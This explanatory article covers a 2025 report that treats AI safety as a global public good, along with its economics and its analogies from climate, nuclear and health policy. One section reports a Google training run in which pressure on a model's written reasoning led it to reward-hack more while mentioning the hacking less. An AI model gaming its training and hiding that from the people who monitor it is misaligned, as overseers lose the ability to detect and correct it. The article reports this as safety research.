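# Elisabeth Siegel on AI Safety as a Global Public Good

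## Who is Elisabeth Siegel, and what is a global public good?

Elisabeth Siegel is a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford who studies how governments, mainly those of the United States and China, came to see artificial intelligence as a national security issue. In March 2025, Siegel and fifteen co-authors published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a report on whether the global public good, an old idea from economics, can help countries cooperate on making AI safe.

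A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Clean air is an example. A global public good is one whose benefits reach people in all countries, such as a stable climate. The authors use "AI safety" to mean measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, from biased decisions to the loss of human control.

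Economists expect public goods to be undersupplied. Everyone benefits from them whether or not they contribute, so most parties wait for others to do so. The authors examine the claim that AI safety is a good of this kind. If it is, companies and governments acting separately will produce too little of it, even when they sincerely want it.

### Siegel's research

Elisabeth Siegel is a doctoral affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre at Oxford. According to the Initiative, Siegel's doctoral project traces "security-oriented AI narratives" in US–China relations and examines why state leaders decide to fund AI and use it in critical state functions. In 2023–24 Siegel was a fellow of the Oxford China Policy Lab, a group whose research aims to reduce global risks from US–China competition, and has also directed a conference there for policymakers on AI and international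 relations.

Siegel also leads the Oxford Technology & Security Nexus, a seminar group that began as the Cyber Strategy & Technology Studies Working Group and draws people from more than ten Oxford departments and centres. The group's *Hilary 2025 Term Card* (2025) covers topics such as technology transfer and foreign aid, the politics of AI standards, technology companies as political actors, and a hacking group that claims to be "ethical".

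Little of Siegel's own writing on AI is public. Siegel's profile pages at the Initiative and Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations list no publications. Apart from the 2025 report, Siegel's publicly available work on AI is mostly talks. OxTalks, the university's events listing, includes one with Blomquist in November 2024 on AI governance and "Track II" diplomacy, or unofficial discussions between experts from rival states. Siegel gave another, "Hybrid Experts and the AI 'Arms Race'", in February 2026.

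Siegel explains the argument behind that second title most fully in a 2026 interview with the podcast Computer Says Maybe. Siegel starts with the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China released in 2017. American media called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Siegel thinks they misread it. China then saw itself as an underdog in AI, and the plan was closer to a wish list, which provinces would carry out unevenly while competing for central government money. Language was part of the problem, because Chinese has no articles, so a line that Americans took as an ambition to be *the* leading AI power could also mean *a* leading one. Siegel leaves open which reading is right.

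The "hybrid experts" are people with roles in both business and government. Siegel's main example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who was already advising the Pentagon when he began warning loudly about China in late 2017. Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which, by Siegel's account, he had in effect proposed. Siegel says the commission's final report, published in 2021, helped spread the language of a race among policymakers and weaken the movement for AI ethics, which shrank into voluntary "responsible AI" programmes.

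Siegel tells a similar story about the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. That fear had the most influence in Washington while figures such as Elon Musk were promoting it, and Siegel's cynical guess is that it lost influence once there was money in AI products. Now, Siegel says, people cite the same danger as a reason to build faster, so that China does not get there first.

The evidence in the interview is mostly about who said what, when, and which officials they knew. It fits Siegel's account, but it would also fit if officials were already worried about China, with a trade war starting, and found in Schmidt a good spokesman for that view. Siegel partly grants this, and says that the race narrative did not depend on one or two people to exist.

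The interview touches on the subject of the 2025 report near the end. Siegel says that as governments have come to treat AI as a security matter, even joint work on safety has started to look like helping the other side, and calls this "a really sad state of affairs". Siegel argues for cooperation because American and Chinese researchers built the academic field of AI together, basic research "helps everybody", and working ties between scientists are useful when their governments distrust each other.

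### How the report came about

Siegel and Blomquist contributed equally, and their names are listed in random order. Blomquist co-founded and directs the Oxford China Policy Lab and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, used to work as a diplomat in the US Mission to China. The report comes from three organisations: the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore; and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

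Four of the sixteen authors work at Concordia AI or at Chinese universities (Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong). Most of the rest belong to Western institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge, Carnegie and the Future of Life Institute, and one is at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. None lists an affiliation with a company that builds frontier AI, although such companies would have to provide much of any increase in AI safety.

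Blomquist and colleagues held a workshop on the draft in December 2024. They compare seven accounts of what the public good is, three of which came from workshop participants: human agency, a shared stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests.

According to a note under the list of names, authorship "does not imply agreement with every point", so any given sentence may not reflect Siegel's opinion. The authors don't recommend policies and instead end with a list of research questions, an approach they describe as suited to an "early stage". It was presumably also easier for people on both sides of the US–China rivalry to agree on questions than on proposals, though the authors don't say so. They do take a fairly strong position on the last page of the main text, where they write that AI safety requires treatment as "a fundamental public good requiring coordinated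 global action".

### Four kinds of goods

A "good" in economics is anything that people value, and "public" has nothing to do with whether a government pays for it. Economists sort goods by two traits. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if a supplier can keep out those who don't pay. The two traits give four combinations, which Blomquist and colleagues illustrate with international examples:

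| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks, Antarctic resources |
| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease, a low risk of world war |

Each box has its own typical problem. Ordinary markets handle oil reasonably well, because anyone who wants a barrel has to buy it. Fish stocks suffer from overuse, because no single fleet can keep the others away and every catch leaves fewer fish. A journal can cover its costs from subscriptions, but this shuts out readers whom it would have cost almost nothing to serve. A stable climate can't be overused the way fish stocks can, but it is hard to get anyone to pay for it, because there is no subscription to sell.

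In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) follow the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom in treating non-rivalry and non-excludability as matters of degree, so the boundaries between types of goods are not sharp. They call a good non-excludable if keeping people out is impractical or too expensive, even if it is possible. A good's type also depends partly on rules that people choose. For example, a scientific finding is almost completely non-rivalrous and spreads freely once it is out, but a journal publisher makes it a club good by putting it behind a paywall. A change in copyright law or in the publisher's policy could make it a public good again.

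Public goods also differ in how widely their benefits reach, from a street lamp that serves one street to an army that serves a country. Stinckwich and colleagues call a public good global when its benefits cross borders and generations and it is hard or impossible to name a limited region that receives them.

### Why public goods run short

The modern theory of public goods goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". Samuelson defined these goods by non-rivalry (excludability entered the textbook definition later) and worked out how much of them a society should want. With bread, each buyer compares the price of a loaf with what it is worth to them. With a public good, everybody consumes the same unit at once, so its cost should be compared with the *sum* of what it is worth to everyone. Samuelson also saw that markets would miss the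 right level because each person has a reason to understate how much the good is worth to them, hoping that others will pay for it.

Mancur Olson extended the point to groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a group with a shared interest often won't act on it, because each member compares the full cost of acting with only their own share of the benefit. Many people had assumed that such groups would naturally act.

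Suppose a safety measure costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of ten states. It is worth 300 in all, so the ten should buy it together. But a state that pays for it alone ends up 70 worse off, so no state will. More generally, if the measure costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* states, the group should want it whenever *n* × *b* is greater than *c*, while a single state will buy it only if *b* is greater than *c*. Public goods therefore go unprovided when *c* is between *b* and *n* × *b*.

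If the ten states split the bill, each pays 10 and comes out 20 ahead. If one drops out and the other nine go ahead, the dropout pays nothing but still gets its 30, because nobody can exclude it. Benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it is called free riding. The remaining nine pay about 11 each and are still well ahead, so more states can drop out. Four states can cover the whole cost at 25 each and still gain 5, but if only three were left, each would owe about 33 for something worth 30. Up to six of the ten can therefore free ride before the deal stops being worthwhile for those who pay, and every state would prefer to be one of those six.

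If the states could exclude those that don't pay, the measure would be a club good and the problem would mostly disappear, because each state would pay 10 to get 30.

Companies face the same problem. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a firm bears the cost of its safety work, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing.

Free riding doesn't always leave a good unsupplied. If the measure in the example were worth 120 to one large state and still 30 to each of the other nine, the large state would gain 20 by paying the entire bill, and it would do so even if nobody helped. Olson called a group privileged when at least one member gains enough to supply the good alone. The term describes the group as a whole. The state that pays nets 20, which is less than the 30 each free rider nets.

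A privileged group can still end up with too little of a public good. The large state counts only its own benefit of 120, so it would refuse a second measure with the same benefits at a cost of 150, although the measure is worth 390 to the ten states together. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that a great power supplying safety by itself may set standards that mainly serve its own interests, and that great powers acting without coordination may push one another into a race.

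The authors use the prisoner's dilemma to describe that kind of rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both contributed. Suppose two states can each spend 100 on safety work that is worth 60 to each state. If both pay, each gains 20. If only one pays, it loses 40 while its rival gains 60, so neither pays and both get nothing.

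Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a state may fear something worse than losing money, namely that its rival will put the resources it saves by not paying into offensive AI or an economic lead. In the privileged group above, the large state was willing to pay because it came out 20 ahead. If paying also gives a rival an advantage that sets the large state back 50, it comes out 30 behind, and the only state that would have supplied the good alone no longer does.

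## In what sense is AI safety a global public good?

The argument that AI safety is a global public good starts from the fact that harm from AI crosses borders. Criminals in one country, for example, can use a model from another to attack hospitals in a third. A measure that prevents such harm therefore protects people everywhere, including in countries that did not contribute to the measure, and protecting one country does not reduce the protection of others. But the developer pays for the measure and receives only part of the benefit, so it does too little safety work.

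Blomquist and colleagues say that AI safety is non-excludable mainly because AI systems and their risks are global. They add that safety research tends to spread. A company can protect a new technique with patents for a while, but the technique usually ends up influencing the whole field, where researchers have long posted their papers and code openly. This second point is weaker because companies can stop publishing openly.

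The argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. The authors count biased decisions and privacy violations as safety problems, but if a Brazilian bank fixes a biased lending model, the fix helps borrowers in Brazil and not people in Norway. Developers also have commercial reasons to prevent some failures. A law firm, for example, will pay more for a model that doesn't invent court cases. Safety is likely to be most undersupplied where the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, as in a large cyberattack, an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI.

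Blomquist and colleagues claim four advantages for treating AI safety as a global public good. This framing gives governments a reason to coordinate, because acting separately is unlikely to get them what they all want. It justifies public investment, because markets won't fund enough safety. It suggests ways to organise and fund the work, borrowed from climate policy and public health. And it allows for privileged groups, in which a great power supplies safety out of self-interest.

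The case for public investment follows directly from undersupply. The case for coordination also assumes that no state would do enough alone, which is in tension with the hope that a great power might. The assumption and the hope could still each be right about different safety measures. For example, the United States could probably pay for most of the world's research on making AI safe, but it can't make Chinese companies use the results.

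### The good and the tools that supply it

An obvious objection is that much of what goes into AI safety is not a public good. Chips running one team's experiments can't run another's at the same time. A researcher who works full-time for Google isn't available to Tsinghua. Companies can keep their discoveries secret.

Blomquist and colleagues accept this. They distinguish the good itself, AI that operates safely, from the tools and resources used to supply it. Computing power, research funding and skilled staff are rivalrous and excludable, and even technical standards may be excludable. Similarly, only one person can receive a given dose of vaccine, but everyone benefits when a disease disappears.

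The distinction answers the objection, but it also limits how useful the idea is. Governments and companies can only buy tools for making AI safe, not safe AI for the whole world directly, and each tool has its own economics. Public goods theory can explain why total spending on these tools is too low, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

The authors sort the elements of AI safety into three levels:

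- The technical level includes safe and reliable systems, open-source tests and safety protocols. The authors compare these to clean air, except that people have to build and maintain them.
- The knowledge level covers scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. This becomes more valuable as more people contribute, but the expertise to use it sits in a few institutions and regions.
- The institutional level covers rules, best practices and procedures for responding to incidents. One country can copy these from another at no loss to either, though it also needs trained people to carry them out, and they may be scarce.

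These levels don't clearly separate the good from the tools for supplying it. The technical level, for example, includes both safe systems, which are the good, and the software for testing them, which is a tool. The authors are unsure whether knowledge is a public good in its own right or a tool for supplying safety.

They also write that testing frameworks can spread widely without losing value. That is true of the software that runs a test, but less so of the questions. Published questions can end up in developers' training data, which inflates models' scores. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, mention this contamination as one reason AI tests can be unreliable. A test that becomes less reliable as more people use it is at least partly rivalrous.

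### What exactly is the good?

Blomquist and colleagues don't settle on any one of the seven accounts of the core good that they compare:

| Candidate | The good | What it would free people from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | Uncontrolled systems, catastrophic failures |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of AI's capabilities and risks | Fragmented research, unequal information |
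| Governance capabilities | Effective systems for governing AI | Gaps in regulation, failures to coordinate |
| Development infrastructure | A fair distribution of the capacity to develop AI | Digital divides |
| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | Automated oppression, algorithmic discrimination |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Gaps in knowledge, safety failures |
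| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Harmful applications, misaligned systems |

Two of these don't fit the definition of a public good very well. To show that development infrastructure is non-excludable, the authors write "development resources openly accessible", and for beneficial AI systems they write "basic AI benefits available to all". These phrases describe goals, because at present a company can refuse to sell its models and a government can restrict their export. The authors make a similar point elsewhere when they say that American limits on technology transfer in January 2025 may undermine the view that AI itself is a global public good.

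The authors' first promising option is human agency, meaning people's ability to make meaningful choices and keep control of their lives. They argue that its loss would affect all of humanity. One advantage of this option is that people want agency for its own sake, as they want clean air, whereas few people want a testing protocol that way. But some people can lose agency while others keep it. Software that sets a warehouse worker's every move reduces the worker's control and may increase the manager's. A government can also use AI to take choices away from its own citizens without affecting anyone abroad. Agency is clearly non-excludable only in the extreme case where humanity loses control of AI.

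The best fit is a narrower version of the technical candidate, a low risk of catastrophe from AI. Like a low risk of world war, it benefits everyone, and nobody can be excluded. But it doesn't cover bias, privacy violations or most of the other everyday harms that the authors include in AI safety.

International groups also use the phrase "global public good" for different things. The Venice statement, by scientists from China and the West, applies it to AI safety, while a Chinese working report from 2024 is mostly about the capacity to govern AI. Twenty-one researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2024. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the declaration treats scientific knowledge as the main public good, although they also say it aims to promote AI itself as one. These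 claims differ because everyone can know what a model is capable of even if only a few can use it.

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI took the broadest view of the good in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*, also from September 2024. Blomquist and colleagues read it as including technical safety, scientific knowledge, institutions and the infrastructure that countries need to develop AI. The body proposed an international scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards, a network to build countries' skills and a global fund to narrow the "AI divide". But the only sentence they quote in which the body uses the phrase "global public good" is about pooling scientific knowledge, which is close to the Manhattan Declaration's position.

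The choice of definition affects what governments would have to pay for. A scientific panel can publish its findings once for everybody, but a fund that buys computing power has to decide who gets it, because computing power given to Kenya can't also go to Bangladesh.

### A test case from Google

Google published a finding in October 2026 that illustrates these distinctions. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it for signs of "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. One tempting way to discourage reward hacking is to penalise a model when its reasoning mentions it.

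Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes one small training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention hacking less.

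The finding is non-rivalrous, since any laboratory can use it at no loss to Google. But Google could have kept it secret, so it was excludable until Google published it.

It is also an easy case. Google analysed a training run it had already done, so the finding probably cost little, and free riding matters less when there is little cost to share. The finding is also only a tool for supplying the public good, which is AI whose misbehaviour people can detect. Other developers supply that good only if they act on the finding and give up a penalty that makes their models' reasoning look cleaner.

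### Safety work that makes AI more powerful

Google's finding gives competitors little help in building more powerful AI, but other safety research does help them. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Bucknall and colleagues mention the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. This makes models safer and also makes them perform better. Some safety measures also need advanced AI to work.

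This entanglement gives states a reason to withhold safety research, even when sharing it would make everyone safer. Blomquist and colleagues reply that the core good remains public even if rivals keep some of the tools to themselves. That is true by definition, but it doesn't give rivals a reason to share those tools.

The authors therefore try to separate the two kinds of work. They list five areas that developers can clearly separate from making AI more capable:

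- monitoring tools that detect harmful content or discriminatory patterns
- testing protocols and evaluation frameworks
- organisational measures, such as plans for responding to incidents
- transparency tools for auditing and explaining what AI does
- basic safety features, such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls

They list four that remain tightly bound up with capabilities:

- alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) that requires an advanced understanding of AI
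- evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning
- reliability improvements that also raise performance
- scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves

Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the authors' main example of research that could make AI both safer and more dangerous, yet two pages later they name interpretability tools among the work that can be "credibly separated" from capabilities. These claims may be compatible, since one interpretability project may help developers improve a model while another only helps auditors inspect it. So an official can't tell from the research area alone whether a particular project is safe to share.

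### Measuring the overlap

Blomquist and colleagues cite one study that measures part of this overlap. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety tests measure anything other than a model's capability. If the tests don't, a company can build a more powerful model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put all the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models and gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely each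 safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher score on any of the safety tests means a safer model.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
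| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

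For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability.

The choice of measure can matter more than the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation with language models' accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation, because it also improves when a model is right more often. A company could report either one as a measure of calibration.

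The results broadly support the authors' two lists. Scalable oversight and alignment, which the authors call entangled, had high correlations, and most of the bias tests had low ones. But Ren and colleagues didn't test interpretability, so their results don't show which list it belongs on. The models they tested are also from 2024 or earlier and much weaker than today's.

More importantly, although the study shows that more capable models do better on many safety tests, it doesn't show whether safety research makes models more capable. Governments worry about that effect, and a state would want to know about it before sharing safety research with a rival.

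The figures do help answer whether AI safety will be undersupplied. If a safety property improves whenever companies build more capable models, companies will supply much of it anyway. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, such as dangerous knowledge. The public good argument is also most useful for these problems, because commercial progress won't solve them.

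### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues looked at the security question directly. They asked whether joint work on safety would push forward the most advanced AI, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They rated four areas of research on each of these risks:

| Area | Advances the most capable AI | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
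| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Rivals can limit the check to facts that both sides have agreed to reveal. One side might hide a flaw in a jointly built system to fake compliance later, but Bucknall and colleagues suggest that open code and rewards for finding flaws would reduce that risk. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an "AI incident", and mostly record what everyone already knows.

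Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Evaluations can reveal how to improve a model's performance. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their systems. Tests for biological or cyber risks may also require knowledge that governments want to protect.

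That helps to explain why Blomquist and colleagues list evaluation frameworks as separable from capabilities, while Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to share. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't make the model more capable, but the people who write the test need to know how to make a pathogen, so the test can be too sensitive to share.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues share three co-authors with Blomquist and colleagues, so the two groups aren't fully independent. Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits of cooperation in each area for later research. This gap matters most for protocols, which are safe to share partly because they contain so little that is new. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend avoiding cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations, which they rate as moderately risky at most.

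Company staff have since endorsed a similar approach. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research, and contributors to the resulting agreement included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They wrote that rivals could share certain verification methods, risk evaluations and standards for managing risk with little or no harm to their competitive position, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. They also proposed sharing thresholds for deciding when a risk is unacceptable, reports of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. They made an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

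Bucknall and several of Blomquist's co-authors contributed to the agreement, so it is not independent support for their views. But it does show that people at competing companies were willing to endorse the idea publicly. The participants also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers already had the methods and didn't use them, so sharing more research would have helped little without stronger incentives to apply it.

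## What do climate, nuclear safety and global health teach about supplying it?

Whether countries can get safety methods into use depends partly on which countries' efforts determine the result. For some public goods, every country's contribution adds to a common total. For others, one careless country can undo everyone else's work. For a third kind, it is enough for one country to succeed. Governments have dealt with all three kinds before, and Blomquist and colleagues look to climate policy, nuclear safety and public health for lessons about AI.

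### Three ways to add up effort

The distinction comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) questioned the usual assumption that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. The assumption holds for aggregate-effort goods. The supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, just as a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. The supply of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and only one has to find it. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same three types to states.

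Suppose three states make efforts of 9, 7 and 2:

| Efforts | Aggregate-effort (sum) | Weakest-link (smallest) | Best-shot (largest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 7 and 2 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| The laggard adds 3: 9, 7 and 5 | 21 | 5 | 9 |
| The leader adds 3: 12, 7 and 2 | 21 | 2 | 12 |
| The leader gives the laggard 3: 6, 7 and 5 | 18 | 5 | 7 |

For an aggregate-effort good, it makes no difference who adds the three units. For a weakest-link good, the leader's extra effort is wasted, and the leader would do better to help the laggard. For a best-shot good, helping the laggard reduces supply, because it takes resources from the state most likely to succeed.

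The temptation to free ride also varies with the type of good. With an aggregate-effort good, a state bears the full cost, *c*, of each unit it adds but gets only its own benefit, *b*, as in the earlier example of ten states. With a weakest-link good, all *n* states have to add a unit before anyone benefits. The total cost is then *n* × *c* and the total benefit is *n* × *b*, so the effort is worthwhile for the group only if *b* is greater than *c*. Each state wants to contribute under the same condition, provided it expects the others to. With a best-shot good, one state's effort is enough, so even a state that would gain by providing the good itself may wait for another to do it.

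Hirshleifer found that undersupply is much milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that experiments in which players chose in turn strongly confirmed this prediction. The result for weakest-link goods assumes that every state can afford its share. A state that can't isn't free riding, and the others may have to pay its share.

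Blomquist and colleagues give an AI example of each type:

- **Aggregate effort:** Countries could develop standards for assessing AI safety together. The authors compare this to the phasing out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, which required both the countries that made them and those that used them to take part.
- **Weakest link:** Every country where people develop or use AI needs basic safety skills and monitoring, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.
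- **Best shot:** One team could make a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, and everyone else could then adopt it.

These categories fit only roughly. The authors' main worry about shared standards is "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with laxer rules. This makes the standards partly a weakest-link good. The best-shot label fits only the discovery of a safety technique, because a single developer that doesn't use it may be enough to cause a disaster.

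### Nuclear safety and the "local first" path

Blomquist and colleagues discuss nuclear safety in only a few sentences, but they use it to suggest that AI regulation could be "local first", with national and regional rules as building blocks for international ones. Countries first regulated nuclear power at home. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to safety improvements in the United States, which eventually contributed to international standards. Blomquist and colleagues see a similar pattern in aviation and food safety. If AI regulation developed this way, governments could use the institutions they already have, and it would stay clear who was responsible for what.

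The main international rules did come later. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which also proposes nuclear safety as a model for AI, describes three conventions. One requires states to immediately report any accident that could spread radiation to other countries, one lets them call on one another for emergency help, and one has them review the safety of one another's power plants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Blomquist's co-authors, co-led the 2025 work, so it is not a fully independent check.

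Neither account mentions Chernobyl. Governments adopted the conventions on reporting and emergency help in September 1986, five months after the explosion there spread radioactive material across Europe. Seven years of stricter American rules had not made the Soviet reactor safe. The history therefore supports the order of events in both accounts, but gives less support to the idea that national rules grow into international ones without a disaster in between.

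### Climate

A stable climate is close to a pure aggregate-effort good, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Blomquist and colleagues expect countries to free ride on one another's cuts. LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required* predicts the same and points out that there is no effective world government to stop them.

Sekeris (2015) points out in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons* that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had modest goals and left out the biggest polluters, and that talks on a stronger agreement broke down in Copenhagen in 2009.

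Besides free riding, countries disagreed about what would be fair. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Blomquist and colleagues quote *Climate Change and Society*, edited by Riley Dunlap and Robert Brulle, for the claim that rich countries have used more than three times their share of the atmosphere. The poorest tenth of the world's people have contributed less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. The UN climate convention therefore includes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but owe different amounts.

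The principle did not stop powerful states from getting their way. Citing the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, Blomquist and colleagues write that in the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, these states pushed to weaken binding commitments and transparency measures, which mattered most to smaller states in immediate danger from climate change.

Differentiated duties for AI would also need a basis other than a country's level of development. The climate convention classes China as a developing country, but it is one of the two leading AI powers. It would make more sense to base a state's duties on the power of the AI its companies build. A state without any advanced developers would then have few duties, whether rich or poor.

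The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, was much more successful than Kyoto. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer members more time to comply and, later, money to help them. Countries that stayed out therefore lost trade, much as non-members are excluded from the benefits of a club good. A treaty on AI safety could work similarly if its members controlled something that outsiders needed, such as advanced chips.

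Climate negotiators also had a shared body of science to work from. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues consider this an important first step towards collective action, but warn that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. Governments can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a coal plant will emit, but they have no comparable unit for the danger from a new AI model, which makes it harder to agree on how much each should do.

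### Global health

Disease surveillance is mostly a weakest-link good, since an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations therefore legally require countries to report epidemics, and the World Internet Conference suggests them as another model for AI. But governments have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting an outbreak early can lead to travel bans and lost trade. AI companies have a similar reason not to report accidents, since they risk lawsuits and lost customers if they do.

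Scientists developed effective COVID-19 vaccines within a year, which was a best-shot success, but the world then failed to share them fairly. Blomquist and colleagues list fair distribution among the things that the world undersupplied. COVAX, the main international scheme for sharing the vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022, when many people in rich countries had already had a third dose.

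A dose of vaccine is a private good, so even though many leaders called vaccines a global public good, somebody still had to decide who would get the first doses. The same problem could arise in AI safety, since the engineers and computing power needed to apply a published method are also scarce.

### What poorer countries stand to lose

In a 2021 article in *Global Public Health*, Nivedita Saksena used the vaccine case to criticise the public goods framework. As Blomquist and colleagues summarise the argument, the framework calls for state action only where private incentives fall short. This reduces the state's role to supporting the market, treats a question of justice as market failure, and draws attention away from the inequalities that decide who gets access.

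The authors also report a postcolonial critique of climate governance, which holds that rules that look neutral can be a means of economic control. Powerful states may write the rules themselves, or impose the same duties on all countries for a problem that some caused more than others. For example, an international rule requiring expensive tests before an AI system is released might barely affect Google but prevent a start-up in Nairobi from releasing its system.

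Blomquist and colleagues mostly accept these criticisms. They reject the reply that safe AI will eventually make every country so rich that distribution hardly matters. They argue that countries with no say now could miss the near-term benefits and be left out of the decisions that shape later ones. They want developing countries to take part in governance, and richer countries to share knowledge and help them build expertise. They also mention a "rights-based lens" as an alternative to talk of market failure, but do not develop it.

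This partly answers the practical worry, but it doesn't answer Saksena. Many ways of splitting the cost of safety would end the undersupply, including unfair ones, so a principle such as differentiated responsibilities has to come from outside public goods theory. Under the theory, rich countries have a selfish reason to help poor ones with weakest-link goods, as when the leader in the example gave three units to the laggard, but they have no such reason to share the profits from AI.

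### Who is responsible?

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken the usual view that leading developers and powerful states are responsible for it. If everyone is responsible, the few organisations that create most of the risk can more easily avoid blame. Companies might also invest less in safety research if others expected them to give away the results.

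The authors reply that cooperation must not reduce the accountability of those with the most power. They offer "local first" as one way to keep responsibilities clear, and advise matching the solution to the problem. If a single company can carry out a safety measure, negotiating a treaty about it could waste time. This is sensible, but somebody still has to make sure the company acts.

### The Hugging Face break-in

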